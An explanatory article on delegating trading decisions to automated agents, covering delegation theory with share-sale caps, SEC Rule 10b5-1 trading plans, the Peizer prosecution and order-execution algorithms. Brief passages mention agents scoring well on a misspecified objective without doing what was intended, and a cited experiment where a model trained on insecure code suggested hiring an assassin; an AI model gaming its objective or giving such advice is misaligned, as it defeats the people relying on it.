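# Written decision rules, opacity and delegation to automated agents in markets

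## What it means to delegate a market decision

Delegating a market decision means letting someone else choose the price, time or quantity of a purchase or sale. Companies have long delegated these decisions to brokers, buyers and sales staff, and many now also use software to set prices in online shops, place large share orders in small parts over time, and reorder supplies. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the decision is made. An automated agent is software that sets prices, places orders or makes purchases for a principal who does not approve each action. The mandate is everything the principal has told the agent to do or not to do, in whatever form.

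*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task. It lists financial trades among irreversible acts and recommends stricter safeguards for them than for drafting an email.

A firm that must sell 100,000 shares it holds in another company could write a schedule to sell 10,000 shares at eleven o'clock on each of the next ten trading days, at no less than $20 a share. The schedule is a decision rule, which maps what the agent observes to a price, a time or a quantity. It is also a written rule, because someone sets it out in text, formula or readable code before anyone applies it. Alternatively, the firm could give a program the records of its last two hundred sales and have it fit a rule that reproduces them. That rule would be a learned policy, which a program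 works out from data or from trial and error and nobody writes down.

The firm could also state only a goal, "get a good price", and leave the method open. Or it could write a paragraph: sell the holding over the next couple of weeks, don't push the price down, speed up if the market looks weak, and check before doing anything unusual. Until recently only a human broker could act on such a paragraph. A language model agent, which is an automated agent built on a large language model, now takes it as its prompt, the text instructions from which the model works. (The form of an instruction can also change what people ask for, which is the subject of an experiment in a later section.)

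### Price, timing and size

Under any form of mandate, something has to determine the price, time and number of shares before a trade can happen. The schedule comes close to settling all three, but it leaves open whether Tuesday's 10,000 shares roll over to Wednesday or wait until the end if the price is $19.50 at eleven on Tuesday. The goal settles none of them. If the firm scores an agent only on average price, the agent might sell 40,000 shares at excellent moments and never sell the rest, scoring well without completing the sale. The agent's discretion consists of the choices that the mandate leaves to it.

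People often describe quite different kinds of rules as "not written down". Suppose the firm's treasurer has sold shares by feel for years. Her rule exists only as a habit. A colleague can ask her about it, though her answer may be wrong. The paragraph of instructions is written down and everyone can read it, but they can't agree on whether the market "looks weak" this morning. The learned policy is as exact as the schedule, because it returns one definite order for any given set of inputs, apart from any randomness its builders put in. But it consists of a mass of fitted numbers that no one can read as a rule. One can still probe it by feeding it invented market conditions and recording the orders it returns.

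### Opaque to whom

Opacity is a given party's inability to read or predict the decision rule, so a rule can be clear to one party and opaque to another. The three parties that come up throughout the subject are the principal, the counterparty (whoever is on the other side of the trade, here the buyers of the shares) and the regulator.

The firm can read its own schedule but wants to keep it hidden from buyers, because a buyer who knows that 10,000 shares arrive at eleven each day can hold back until then. Even without reading the schedule, a buyer may be able to predict the rule after watching for three or four days. A regulator who asks for the schedule gets a page with the answers to most questions.

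A firm that delegates selling to a learned policy can give a regulator the whole program, and both may still have little idea why it sold at a given price. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) observes that machine learning routinely makes the goals and behaviour of AI agents opaque, and that how neural networks do what they do remains largely mysterious. It also notes that developers add their own prompts, generally hidden, to whatever the user writes. A firm that gives its agent a paragraph of instructions may therefore not have seen all the text the agent works from.

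### Why leave any discretion

The agent will know things when it trades that the firm does not know when it writes the mandate, such as how many buyers there are and how fast the price falls when shares arrive. The firm might prefer to fix everything in advance, but a mandate that is too tight keeps the agent from using that knowledge, and one that is too loose lets the agent use it for ends that are not quite the firm's.

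Bengt Holmström gave this trade-off its standard form in his 1978 doctoral thesis and in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his delegation problem, the agent observes the state, meaning the facts that determine the right action, and the principal does not. The two would choose somewhat different actions in the same state. The principal cannot make payments that depend on what the agent does, so it can only restrict the agent to a set of permitted actions, from which the agent chooses the one it likes best. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), Holmström found conditions under which the best permitted set is a single interval, and showed that the agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

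The share sale fits the textbook case if we simplify it slightly. Suppose the firm delegates only the number of shares to sell today, and considers every number from 0 to 50,000 equally likely to be the right one. Measured in units of 50,000 shares, the right number is the state θ, which is uniform on [0,1]. If the agent sells a, the firm's loss is (a − θ)². The agent's loss is (a − θ − b)², so in every state it prefers to sell b more than the firm would. A broker who earns a fee for finishing early might have this bias. If the agent is software, the bias means that the action that scores best on whatever the program optimises is b above the right one.

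For b below 1/2, the best mandate is a cap at 1 − b, with complete freedom below it. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, call the result classical and give a short proof. Under a cap c, the agent sells θ + b when that is below c and sells c otherwise, so the cap binds in states above c − b. Moving the cap slightly changes nothing in the other states. Where the cap binds, the agent sells the same number in every state, so the firm is in effect choosing one number for all of those states. With squared losses, the best choice is their average. The states from c − b to 1 average (1 + c − b)/2, which equals c exactly when c = 1 − b. The cap then binds in states above 1 − 2b.

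Jain and Roy argue for a ceiling, rather than a floor or a list of approved amounts, because the agent already prefers higher actions than the principal does. When the agent gets its favourite action, or anything higher, the principal loses at least b². The principal can reduce this loss below b² only by lowering the agent's high choices, and a single ceiling does that best.

A share 1 − 2b of the states lies below the point where the cap starts to bind, and the loss in each is b². In the remaining share 2b, the agent sells 1 − b while the right number is spread evenly over an interval of width 2b, which gives an average squared error of (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Weighting the two losses by their shares gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

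If b = 0.2, the agent wants to sell 10,000 shares more than it should. The best cap is 0.8, or 40,000 shares, and it binds on the 40% of days when the right number is above 30,000. On a day when 15,000 would be right, the agent sells 25,000 and the cap has no effect. On a day when 35,000 would be right, the agent would sell 45,000, but the cap limits it to 40,000. The table compares this cap with other mandates. The typical miss is the square root of the expected loss, converted to shares.

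| Mandate for the day | Expected loss | Typical miss (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell exactly 25,000 | 0.083 | 14,400 |
| Sell whatever seems right | 0.040 | 10,000 |
| The same, but at most 45,000 | 0.031 | 8,800 |
| The same, but at most 40,000 | 0.029 | 8,600 |
| The same, but at most 35,000 | 0.032 | 8,900 |

Here, giving a biased agent complete freedom still works much better than fixing the number in advance. The cap makes the loss about a quarter smaller than under complete freedom, and setting it 5,000 shares too high or too low adds little to the loss. The best cap leaves the firm no worse off than full discretion in any state, because the miss is at most 10,000 shares where the cap binds, and an unconstrained agent always misses by 10,000. As the bias b grows, the best cap falls, and at b = 1/2 it binds in every state. The agent then has no discretion, and the loss is 1/12 (0.083),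 the same as with a fixed number.

### Where a plain cap is not the best mandate

The result depends on the states being evenly spread. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) gives a two-point example, restated here in shares. The right number to sell is either 20,000 or 45,000, with equal chances, and the agent wants to sell 5,000 more than that. If the firm permits only those two amounts, the agent picks the right one each time, because the wrong one is much further from what it wants to sell. No cap can do this, because even the best one, at 45,000, lets the agent sell 25,000 on days when 20,000 is right. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study the general problem and find that an interval is the best permitted set when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

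The example also delegates only one number, whereas a real sale involves a price, a time and a size. Limiting each separately can work less well than limiting them jointly. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives a uniform example with two decisions. When the bias is one half or more, separate limits would remove all discretion, but the best mandate, a joint budget for both decisions, leaves some. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study a case closer to an actual market, in which an organisation buys through a division that spends too freely. Under some assumptions about suppliers' costs, the organisation does best to set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division offer suppliers any terms below it. The equivalent for the share sale would be a minimum price for each size of block.

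### An enforceable cap and a known bias

Two assumptions carry most of the weight. The first is that the cap holds, on both sides.

If the firm keeps the final decision for itself, the agent only gives advice, and a biased agent slants it. Jain and Roy's formulas for this case, which economists call cheap talk, imply that with b = 0.2 the agent can credibly convey only whether the right number is below or above 5,000. The expected loss is then 0.061, about double the loss under the cap. For a firm that can bind itself only partly, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) find in *Relational delegation* that a cap below which the agent decides freely is still optimal for any smooth distribution of states, provided the bias is small.

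The agent must be unable to exceed the cap. An instruction in the prompt to stop at 40,000 is weaker than a hard limit, which separate software enforces whatever the agent decides. A later section covers how firms build hard limits.

The second assumption is that the firm knows b, and this is the hardest one to justify for automated agents. Suppose the firm sets its cap at 40,000 for a bias of 0.2, but the true bias is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.088, slightly more than if the firm allowed no discretion at all. If the agent instead prefers to sell too little, the cap never binds and the firm needs a floor.

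*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a principal can minimize its worst-case loss when it knows only that the agent's bias is upward and no larger than some bound, and doesn't know how likely each state is. The optimal mandate always permits one low default amount, forbids a band just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range whose floor and ceiling the principal draws at random. For a bound of 0.2, this mandate guarantees a loss of at most 0.0393, barely better than the 0.04 guaranteed by giving the agent full discretion. For a bound of 0.5, the mandate is worth using because it lowers the maximum loss from 0.25 to 0.17. To apply this result, a firm still has to know the direction of the bias and a limit to its size.

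Hadfield and Koh explain why it is hard to build a software agent with b equal to zero. A designer cannot write down everything the agent should care about, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. So although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They point to more ordinary faults, such as a badly specified objective or an agent that scores well without doing what its designers meant.

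If the agent's bias, b, came from a badly specified objective, it would be fixed, and a firm could estimate it from enough past trades. Hadfield and Koh doubt that the bias is reliably fixed. They cite work disputing that language models have stable preferences, and an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. If the bias can shift with the wording of a prompt or the developer's next round of training, the firm has no single b to put into the formula. It can still cap the day's sales at 40,000 shares, but it would have to base that cap on how large a mistake it could tolerate.

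## Trading plans written in advance: amount, price and date

The cap in the share-sale example restrains the agent, but US insider-trading law gives people a reason to write a mandate that restrains the principal. A company director who plans to sell shares in June may learn in May that the quarter is going badly. If she decides to sell after that, she appears to be acting on what she knows. If she settled the sale in January and has had no say in it since, she can answer that she made the decision before she learned about the quarter.

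The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made this answer a legal defence in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, under the title *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. Under the rule, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if she is aware of it when she buys or sells. Nobody has to show that the information prompted the trade.

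A person who relies on the defence must prove three things. First, before becoming aware of the inside information, she had made a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade for her, or adopted a written trading plan. Second, that arrangement determined the trade in a way the rule accepts. Third, the trade followed the arrangement, and she made no offsetting trade.

### Fixed terms, a formula or a handover

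An arrangement can state the amount, price and date of a trade, or it can contain "a written formula or algorithm, or computer program" that determines all three. It can also leave these decisions to someone else. In that case, it must not permit the person whose trades it covers "any subsequent influence over how, when, or whether" to trade, and anyone who does have that influence must be unaware of the inside information when using it.

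Suppose the firm with 100,000 shares to sell works closely with the company that issued them, has promised to keep that company's secrets, and so may learn inside information at any time. Its schedule fits the fixed-terms route under the rule's own definitions. (A market order trades at whatever price is available, a limit order only at the stated price or better.)

| Term | What counts under the rule | In the firm's schedule |
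|---|---|---|
| Amount | A number of securities, or a dollar value of them | 10,000 shares a day |
| Price | A limit price, a particular dollar price, or the market price on a particular date | A limit of $20 |
| Date | Market order: the day of the year for executing it, or as soon afterwards as best execution allows. Limit order: a day on which the order is in force | Each of the ten trading days |

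These definitions are looser than they sound. A date is a day, so the firm doesn't need to specify "eleven o'clock", and a limit price sets only the minimum the buyer must pay. But if the firm wants shares left unsold on Tuesday to roll over to Wednesday, the plan has to provide for it. A treasurer who decides this on Wednesday morning is changing an amount, possibly while she has inside information.

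A trader can combine the routes. Gibson Dunn's *April 2025 10b5-1 C&DI Updates* (2025) reproduces the SEC staff's answers to questions about the rule, as revised on 25 April 2025. In one example, a woman sets up a trust, specifies that it shall sell 1,000 shares each quarter, and keeps no other control over it. The staff say she has the defence. She may fix one or two of amount, price and date herself and leave the rest to a third party, as long as she has no later influence over the trade and the third party is not aware of inside information when deciding the rest.

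In a more realistic example, a plan provides for selling 5,000 shares a month at $20 or more, on a day the broker picks in the second or third week. This also works, on the same two conditions. If a sale must be reduced to stay within a legal volume limit, the plan can either contain a written formula for the reduction or leave it to the broker, in which case the handover conditions apply.

The law therefore accepts a mandate with a floor and some discretion above it, much like those in delegation theory, but for the opposite reason. Holmström's principal gives the agent discretion because the agent knows more, whereas an insider may give it only to someone who lacks the inside information.

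The staff apply the defence strictly when a trader keeps some control over a trade, even if he doesn't use it. A man who buys an option to sell 10,000 shares at a set price within a year has fixed the amount and the price, but he still chooses the day, so he has no defence if he exercises the option while aware of inside information. He would have one if, when he bought the option, he had told his broker to exercise it on the expiry date if it was then worth exercising. Another man borrows $1 million against $2 million of stock, the price falls, and the lender sells some of the stock to cover the loan. He didn't decide to sell, but he still has no defence, because he could have stopped the sale by putting up more collateral.

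### What the 2022 amendments added

For its first two decades, Rule 10b5-1 had no waiting period. An insider could adopt a plan on Monday and sell on Tuesday, run several plans at once and cancel any that looked unfavorable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that insiders who traded within 60 days of adopting a plan made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months. *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025) links 158,000 sales by executives to the dates of their plans and finds substantial abnormal returns on trades that used these loopholes.

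The SEC amended the rule in December 2022. An insider now has to act in good faith throughout the life of a plan as well as when adopting it. Directors and officers must certify in a written plan that they are not aware of inside information and are not scheming to evade the law. And trading can't start at once:

- Directors and officers wait 90 days after adoption, or until two business days after the company publishes results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, but never more than 120 days.
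- Anyone else except the issuer (the company whose shares they are) waits 30 days. The firm in the example belongs here.
- The issuer itself has no waiting period.

The 120-day ceiling can allow sales to start shortly before results are published. If a director adopts a plan on 5 January and her company publishes its first-quarter results on 10 May, the 90 days end on 5 April and the second business day after the results is 12 May at the earliest. But the 120 days end on 5 May, so her sales can start before the results are out. Such cases may become more common. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026) describes the SEC's proposal of 5 May 2026 to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. SRFC expects that waiting periods for plans adopted in the first or third quarter would then reach the maximum more often.

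The amendments also stop insiders from choosing among plans after the fact. A person other than the issuer can have only one qualifying plan for open-market trades at a time. The narrow exceptions include a later plan that begins once the earlier one has finished, and sales that only cover tax on vesting shares. A plan to sell everything in a single trade qualifies only once in twelve months.

Any change to the amount, price or timing ends the plan and counts as the adoption of a new one. If the firm lowers its floor from $20 to $19 after three days, it must meet every condition again, including being unaware of inside information and waiting 30 days. Without this provision, an insider could largely avoid the waiting period by keeping an old plan and editing it whenever news arrived. Replacing a broker doesn't count as a change if the new broker gets identical instructions. In the staff's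 view, placing an extra order outside the plan doesn't count either, although that order is not itself protected.

Stopping a plan is harder to police because the rule covers purchases and sales, and an insider who cancels after hearing good news has made neither. In an earlier version of their study, summarised by the consultancy CRA, Kim, Kim and Rajgopal found that share prices tended to rise after insiders terminated plans, which suggests that some insiders were cancelling because of good news. The staff can respond only indirectly, since a termination can cast doubt on whether the insider acted in good faith, and she can then lose the defence for sales already made.

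*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) finds that insiders waited longer before selling and made fewer opportunistic sales ahead of price drops and earnings misses. The earlier version also reports that plans became more expensive for insiders and share prices less efficient. In *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, Honigsberg and Jackson (2026) accept that opportunistic trading fell but doubt that the waiting period explains the whole drop. Since 2020, law firms had been urging companies to tighten their own procedures, for example by requiring legal approval before anyone adopts a plan, and these procedures are often stricter than the law. The study can't separate the two causes. If Honigsberg and Jackson are right, part of the improvement comes from the people who review plans, and a firm that copied only the rule's text would benefit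 less.

### A precise plan adopted on the wrong day

In the best-known prosecution under the rule, the problem was what the executive knew when he adopted his plans, not the plans' terms. Terren Peizer was chairman and chief executive of Ontrak, a health-care company with one very large customer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO and Chairman of Florida-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*, he adopted a plan in May 2021 shortly after learning that the customer had serious reservations about continuing. He adopted another in August, about an hour after Ontrak's chief negotiator confirmed that the customer would probably leave. Two brokers, a senior colleague and lawyers warned him to allow a waiting period, but he refused and started selling on the next trading day after adopting each plan. Six days after he adopted the August plan, Ontrak announced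 the loss of the customer and its shares fell by more than 44%.

The SEC announced civil charges against Peizer on 1 March 2023 (SEC, 2023). The Justice Department brought a parallel criminal case, which it calls the first insider-trading prosecution based exclusively on these plans. Peizer's lawyers argued that he had disclosed the plans within the company and that its insider-trading compliance officer had approved them (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). A jury convicted him in June 2024. In 2025 the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, fined him $5.2 million and ordered him to forfeit $12.7 million.

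President Trump granted Peizer a full pardon in January 2026, except for fines or restitution already paid (*Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2026). On 7 August the SEC moved to drop its civil case permanently. Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, reports that the agency said this decision does not necessarily reflect its position in any other case. Neither the pardon nor the dismissal is a ruling on what the rule means, and its text still requires that the insider be unaware of inside information when adopting the plan.

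Dunshee thinks the facts are unlikely to recur now that directors and officers must wait 90 days. That is clearly right for the August plan, under which Peizer could not have sold before November. It is less clear for the May plan, because 90 days from a date in May end between 30 July and 29 August, and the bad news came out on 19 August. Some sales might still have come before the news, depending on the day he adopted the plan and when Ontrak published its results. In most cases inside information goes stale during the waiting period, but it is still necessary to find out what the person knew, which can't be learned from reading the plan.

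Companies now have their own reason to look into trading plans before approving them. *NYAG Takes Action Against Public Company for Approving Insider 10b5-1 Plan* (Ervine, 2026) describes a case in which New York's attorney general pursued a company for approving its chief executive's plan during an undisclosed manufacturing crisis. New York's statute, unlike federal law, does not require proof of an intent to defraud.

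### When the rule stays fixed and the input moves

British regulators once had a close equivalent of the US defence. The Model Code, the Financial Conduct Authority's former dealing rules, provided for trading plans that fixed the terms, gave discretion to an independent third party, or used a written formula, algorithm or computer program. The UK Market Abuse Regulation (UK MAR) now governs. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, UK MAR can protect a trade that carries out a genuine obligation from before the person had inside information. A standing instruction that the person is free to withdraw may not be such an obligation. The British prohibition is also wider than the US one in that it covers using inside information to cancel or amend an existing order.

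The commentary's main example is an executive who tells an agent to keep his employer's shares below 25% of his investment portfolio. The agent monitors an account worth £1 million, of which £250,000 is in those shares. The executive then moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent doesn't monitor. The value of the shares hasn't changed, but they now make up 31.25% of the £800,000 left in the monitored account, so the agent sells.

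If the proceeds stay in the account, the agent must sell £50,000 of shares, reducing the holding to £200,000, to get back to 25%. Each £4 withdrawn from the account therefore causes the agent to sell £1 of shares. If the executive also withdraws the £50,000, the agent sells another £12,500. He can therefore trigger share sales when he chooses by withdrawing cash, without editing the instruction.

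The commentary compares two executives whose cash transfers each trigger an automatic sale. One moves the cash to buy a house. The other knows that next week's results will be bad and moves the cash in order to trigger the sale. Both leave the same record of one transfer and one automatic order. Under UK MAR the question is whether the executive used the inside information, so the two cases can have different outcomes. The commentary points out that a conventional formula-based plan has the same weakness, with or without an AI agent.

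The executive might satisfy a literal reading of the US rule, since the formula route contains no separate ban on later influence. The staff have read the rule more strictly. One company's buyback plan would automatically reduce the total to be bought by the number of shares the company reported buying in private deals. Although the formula was fixed, the staff's view was that the defence would not be available, because the company could effectively modify the plan by making private purchases while aware of inside information.

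By the same reasoning, the 25% instruction would probably fail in the United States even if the executive never touched the cash, because his ability to withdraw it is enough. This is an inference, as the staff have not answered that question. Following an answer the staff gave about trusts, the plan could settle the input in advance or leave it to someone who won't consult the insider. For example, it could calculate the 25% from a list of holdings fixed on the day of adoption and valued at current market prices, regardless of what he has withdrawn since.

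### Learned policies and prompts under the same wording

The rule defines amount, price and date, but not "algorithm" or "computer program". The staff's revised answers deal with brokers, trusts, options and pension accounts. How a learned policy fits the rule is therefore mostly a matter of interpretation.

A director might attach to her plan a frozen model, which is a program that was fitted to past sales and whose numbers will not change. Each morning it returns a number of shares and a limit price for that day. The staff have settled that a formula, algorithm or computer program must be in writing. A file of fitted numbers is written in the sense that it is complete and on record before the first trade, although no person composed the rule it contains. The wording does not require anyone to understand the program. A frozen model therefore has a good case for qualifying under the formula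 route, provided that the plan includes the program itself and not just a description, names the data it reads, and fixes any random draws. The director, who has to prove that each sale followed the plan, could then rerun the program on the recorded data and get the same orders.

The model's inputs pose a harder problem. A written formula could require the sale of 10,000 shares on any day when the company's internal sales forecast drops by 5%. A director could adopt this formula without having any inside information, and it would determine every trade, yet each trade would exploit inside information. Only the good-faith condition would prevent this. A regulator who reads the formula will notice that it uses the forecast. In a learned policy with two hundred inputs, one of which tracks the company's unpublished orders, the same dependence on inside information would be a few numbers among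 thousands. A regulator would learn more about such a plan from its list of inputs than from the model.

Any change to amount, price or timing ends a plan, so whether a model that keeps updating follows a single plan depends on what the plan includes. The frozen model's order on day *t* is *f*(*x*ₜ, *w*), where *x*ₜ is that day's data and *w* the fitted numbers. In an updating model, a procedure *U* also changes the numbers, so that *w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ). If the plan includes *U* and the starting numbers, then the data up to day *t* determine the order on day *t*, and nobody has chosen anything since adoption. A limit price set at the average of the last ten closing prices also moves daily, and it would be odd to call that a new plan each morning. But a court could also define the plan as the model as it stood on the day of adoption, and the text doesn't specify which reading is correct.

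The argument for the updating model gets much weaker once people intervene. If the director picks the new training data, she influences her own sales. If a vendor releases a new version that trades differently, the change looks like adopting a new plan, and with monthly versions a 90-day waiting period would never end. The director could instead use the handover route and treat the vendor's engineers as the third party, but then she can have no say in what they do, and they must be unaware of the inside information.

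The remaining case is a prompt that gives the agent broad discretion, such as the firm's paragraph of instructions, which ended by telling the agent to check before doing anything unusual. It doesn't state the amount, price and date for each trade. One could argue that the prompt, a frozen language model and its settings together make up a computer program, but that would bring back the questions about frozen models. The handover route is a more natural fit, but the instruction to check removes the legal defence because it gives the firm influence over whether to sell, even though most people would consider such a check prudent in a powerful agent. An open chat window through which the treasurer could send new instructions also removes the defence, even if she never sends any.

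Suppose the firm deletes that clause and gives up any influence over the trades. The rule requires that "any other person" with influence be unaware of the inside information. If software is not a person, this condition does not apply to it, and an agent with access to the firm's confidential files could trade without violating the rule's wording. A court would probably not welcome that result, and the staff's answers assume a third party who is capable of being unaware. The good-faith condition could again cover such trades, but the wording does not make this clear. The Mondaq commentary recommends focusing on what information reaches the agent, and warns that separate AI products are not separate enough if they share memory, credentials or data stores.

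Organisations also have a second defence, which does not require a plan. A firm can show that "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the inside information and that it had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. That individual is easy to identify when the treasurer chooses the trading date, but if an automated agent chooses it, the firm may have to name whoever wrote the prompt, or may have no one to name.

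## Rules for splitting and timing large orders

A trading plan can specify how many shares a broker must sell on a given day without specifying how to sell them during trading hours. Brokers often leave that to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into smaller ones and times them. Some of these programs follow a one-line rule, while others follow a formula or a learned policy.

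Suppose the firm with 100,000 shares decides to sell all of them in one day. The exchange keeps a limit order book, which lists the prices and quantities at which people are willing to trade. If the book contains bids for 3,000 shares at $20.00, 4,000 at $19.98 and 5,000 at $19.95, a market order to sell 10,000 shares uses up the first two bids and part of the third, and the firm gets an average of just under $19.98 a share. An order to sell all 100,000 shares at once would run through many more bids, each lower than the last. Institutions split their orders for this reason, as SEC staff (2014) explain in a review of research on high-frequency trading.

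*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) separates two effects of a sale on the price. Temporary impact is the dip that disappears once new bids replace the used ones. Permanent impact is the part that remains because other traders have noticed the selling and lowered what they will pay. Splitting the order reduces the temporary impact by giving new bids time to arrive. But the price can move for unrelated reasons while the firm still holds shares, so a slower sale makes the proceeds less certain.

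### Equal slices, expected volume and actual volume

The simplest written rule splits the order equally across the intervals. With five intervals, the firm sells 20,000 shares in each. Traders call this TWAP, for time-weighted average price.

Even this rule needs a second line for shares that don't sell. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) uses as a benchmark, the program offers each slice as a limit order and sells whatever is left at the end with a market order. If the price falls all day, few of the limit orders find a buyer and most of the holding goes in one large order at the close, which is just what splitting should prevent. (Equal slices at equal intervals are also easy for other traders to predict, a problem for a later section.)

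A second rule divides the order in proportion to the volume that the firm expects in each interval. If 30% of a day's trading usually takes place in the first interval, the program sells 30% of the order then. Such programs are named after the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total value of all trades over a period divided by the number of shares traded. *VWAP*, from the software company CQG, describes a program that can estimate the pattern of trading from the volumes of earlier days. The user chooses the size of the order and the start and end times. At the end time, the program accepts a worse price to complete the slices already in the market and cancels the rest, so part of the order may go unfilled.

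Under a participation rule, the firm sells a fixed share of the volume that actually occurs. Suppose the firm expects a million shares to trade during the day and chooses 10%. The table shows a day on which news arrives at the start of the third interval and trading picks up.

| Interval | Expected volume | Actual volume | Equal slices | VWAP | 10% of actual volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
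| 2 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0 |

The participation rule sells four times as much as the VWAP rule in the third interval and finishes halfway through the fourth. On a day when only 500,000 shares traded, it would leave the firm with half its holding unsold at the close. The rate can also change during the order. In an example from Interactive Brokers, it rises from 2% towards 5% of volume. If market volume is steady, purchases grow from about 5,400 shares in the first 15-minute period to about 11,400 in the sixth.

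VWAP is also a benchmark for scoring brokers. But *Implementation Shortfall*, an article on execution algorithms, points out that a program that follows the volume pattern will probably match the VWAP even if its own trading moves the price. When a firm's sales push the price down, they lower both the firm's average price and the market's, so the comparison hides the loss. The usual alternative is to measure the implementation shortfall, which is the difference between the proceeds and what the shares were worth when the order started. According to the research firm Greenwich (2021), algorithms aimed at this measure handled 20% of algorithmic volume in 2020 and were among the three most popular kinds, along with VWAP algorithms and those that trade only in venues that don't display orders.

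### The Almgren-Chriss schedule

Almgren and Chriss look for the schedule with the lowest expected shortfall for a given amount of risk. They divide the available time T into intervals of length τ. The firm starts with X shares, sells nⱼ during interval j, and has xⱼ left afterwards, so nⱼ = xⱼ₋₁ − xⱼ.

Selling n shares in an interval of length τ lowers the average price received by (η/τ)n, where η measures temporary impact. Across the n shares, this price drop costs (η/τ)n². The expected cost of a schedule that sells nⱼ shares in interval j is therefore (η/τ) times the sum of the nⱼ², plus the bid-ask spread, fees and permanent impact, which cost almost the same under any schedule. For a fixed total number of shares, the sum of squares is smallest when the slices are equal, so equal slices have the lowest expected cost.

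To measure risk, the model treats the price as a random walk with volatility σ. In each interval, the random price change affects all the shares the firm has not yet sold. The variance of the total effect is σ²τ times the sum of the xⱼ², and selling early reduces this sum.

The firm then minimises expected cost plus λ times variance, where λ is the number of dollars of expected cost that it will pay to remove one squared dollar of variance. Setting the derivative with respect to each xⱼ to zero gives

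xⱼ₋₁ − 2xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ = (λσ²τ²/η) xⱼ

apart from a small correction that vanishes as the intervals get shorter. The left side is nⱼ − nⱼ₊₁. Each slice is therefore larger than the next one by a fixed fraction of the shares that remain between the two. Exponentials solve an equation of this form, and requiring the holding to start at X and end at zero leaves one solution for the shares remaining at time t:

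x(t) = X sinh(k(T − t)) / sinh(kT)

Here sinh(u) is (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2, and for short intervals k is close to √(λσ²/η).

For 100,000 shares, five intervals and kT = 2, the fixed fraction is 16.2%. The formula leaves 65,500 shares after the first interval, so the firm sells 34,500. The second slice is smaller by 16.2% of those 65,500 shares, or about 10,600, so the firm sells 23,900. The last three slices are 17,100, 13,200 and 11,300. As k approaches zero, so does the fraction, and each slice approaches 20,000 shares.

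To see what the firm gains by selling early, suppose selling 20,000 shares in an interval lowers the average price it receives by 10 cents, and the price typically moves 20 cents per interval even without its sales.

| Schedule | Slices (thousands of shares) | Expected cost of temporary impact | Typical variation in proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| k near 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | $10,000 | $21,900 |
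| kT = 1 | 24.4, 21.4, 19.2, 17.8, 17.1 | $10,200 | $20,200 |
| kT = 2 | 34.5, 23.9, 17.1, 13.2, 11.3 | $11,800 | $16,400 |
| Everything at once | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $50,000 | $0 |

The first step away from equal slices reduces the variation by 8% and raises the cost by less than 2%. Almgren and Chriss show that this kind of trade-off holds in general, and conclude that equal slices are, in a sense, never the best choice for anyone who dislikes risk at all.

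X and T are instructions that set how much to sell and by when. The volatility σ is a forecast of how much the price will move, η is an estimate of how much the firm's selling lowers the price, and λ is a matter of taste. If σ doubles, k doubles and the firm sells earlier. If η is four times as large, k halves and the slices become more equal in size. With no deadline, the firm would cut its holding to about 37% of its starting size in a time of 1/k, so setting T much longer than that has little effect on the schedule.

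Someone who sees only the schedule can work out k but not which judgement produced it. A broker who wants to finish early could overstate the volatility or persuade the firm to be more cautious, and either could produce the same front-loaded schedule. To check a written rule like this, the firm needs the formula, the parameter values and the reasons for those values.

The order size X has no effect on the proportions, so the firm would sell a million shares over the same day in slices of 345,000, 239,000 and so on. Almgren and Chriss admit that this seems wrong. The result follows from their assumption that impact is linear, and they suggest using a different η for large orders. The lecture slides *Market impact models and optimal execution algorithms* report that the average price change over a large order instead follows a square-root law, so an order four times as large moves the price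 only twice as far.

The firm could print the whole schedule before the market opens. Almgren and Chriss prove that if the firm recalculates halfway through, the formula returns the rest of the original plan, because past moves in a random walk don't help predict later ones. A written rule can still adapt to price moves. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) describes work by Lorenz and Almgren from 2007 showing that selling faster after the price has moved in the seller's favour gives a better balance of cost and variance than any fixed schedule.

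Almgren and Chriss advise traders to watch the market for unexpected events and change course quickly when they occur. A program does this only if someone has written down what to watch for.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

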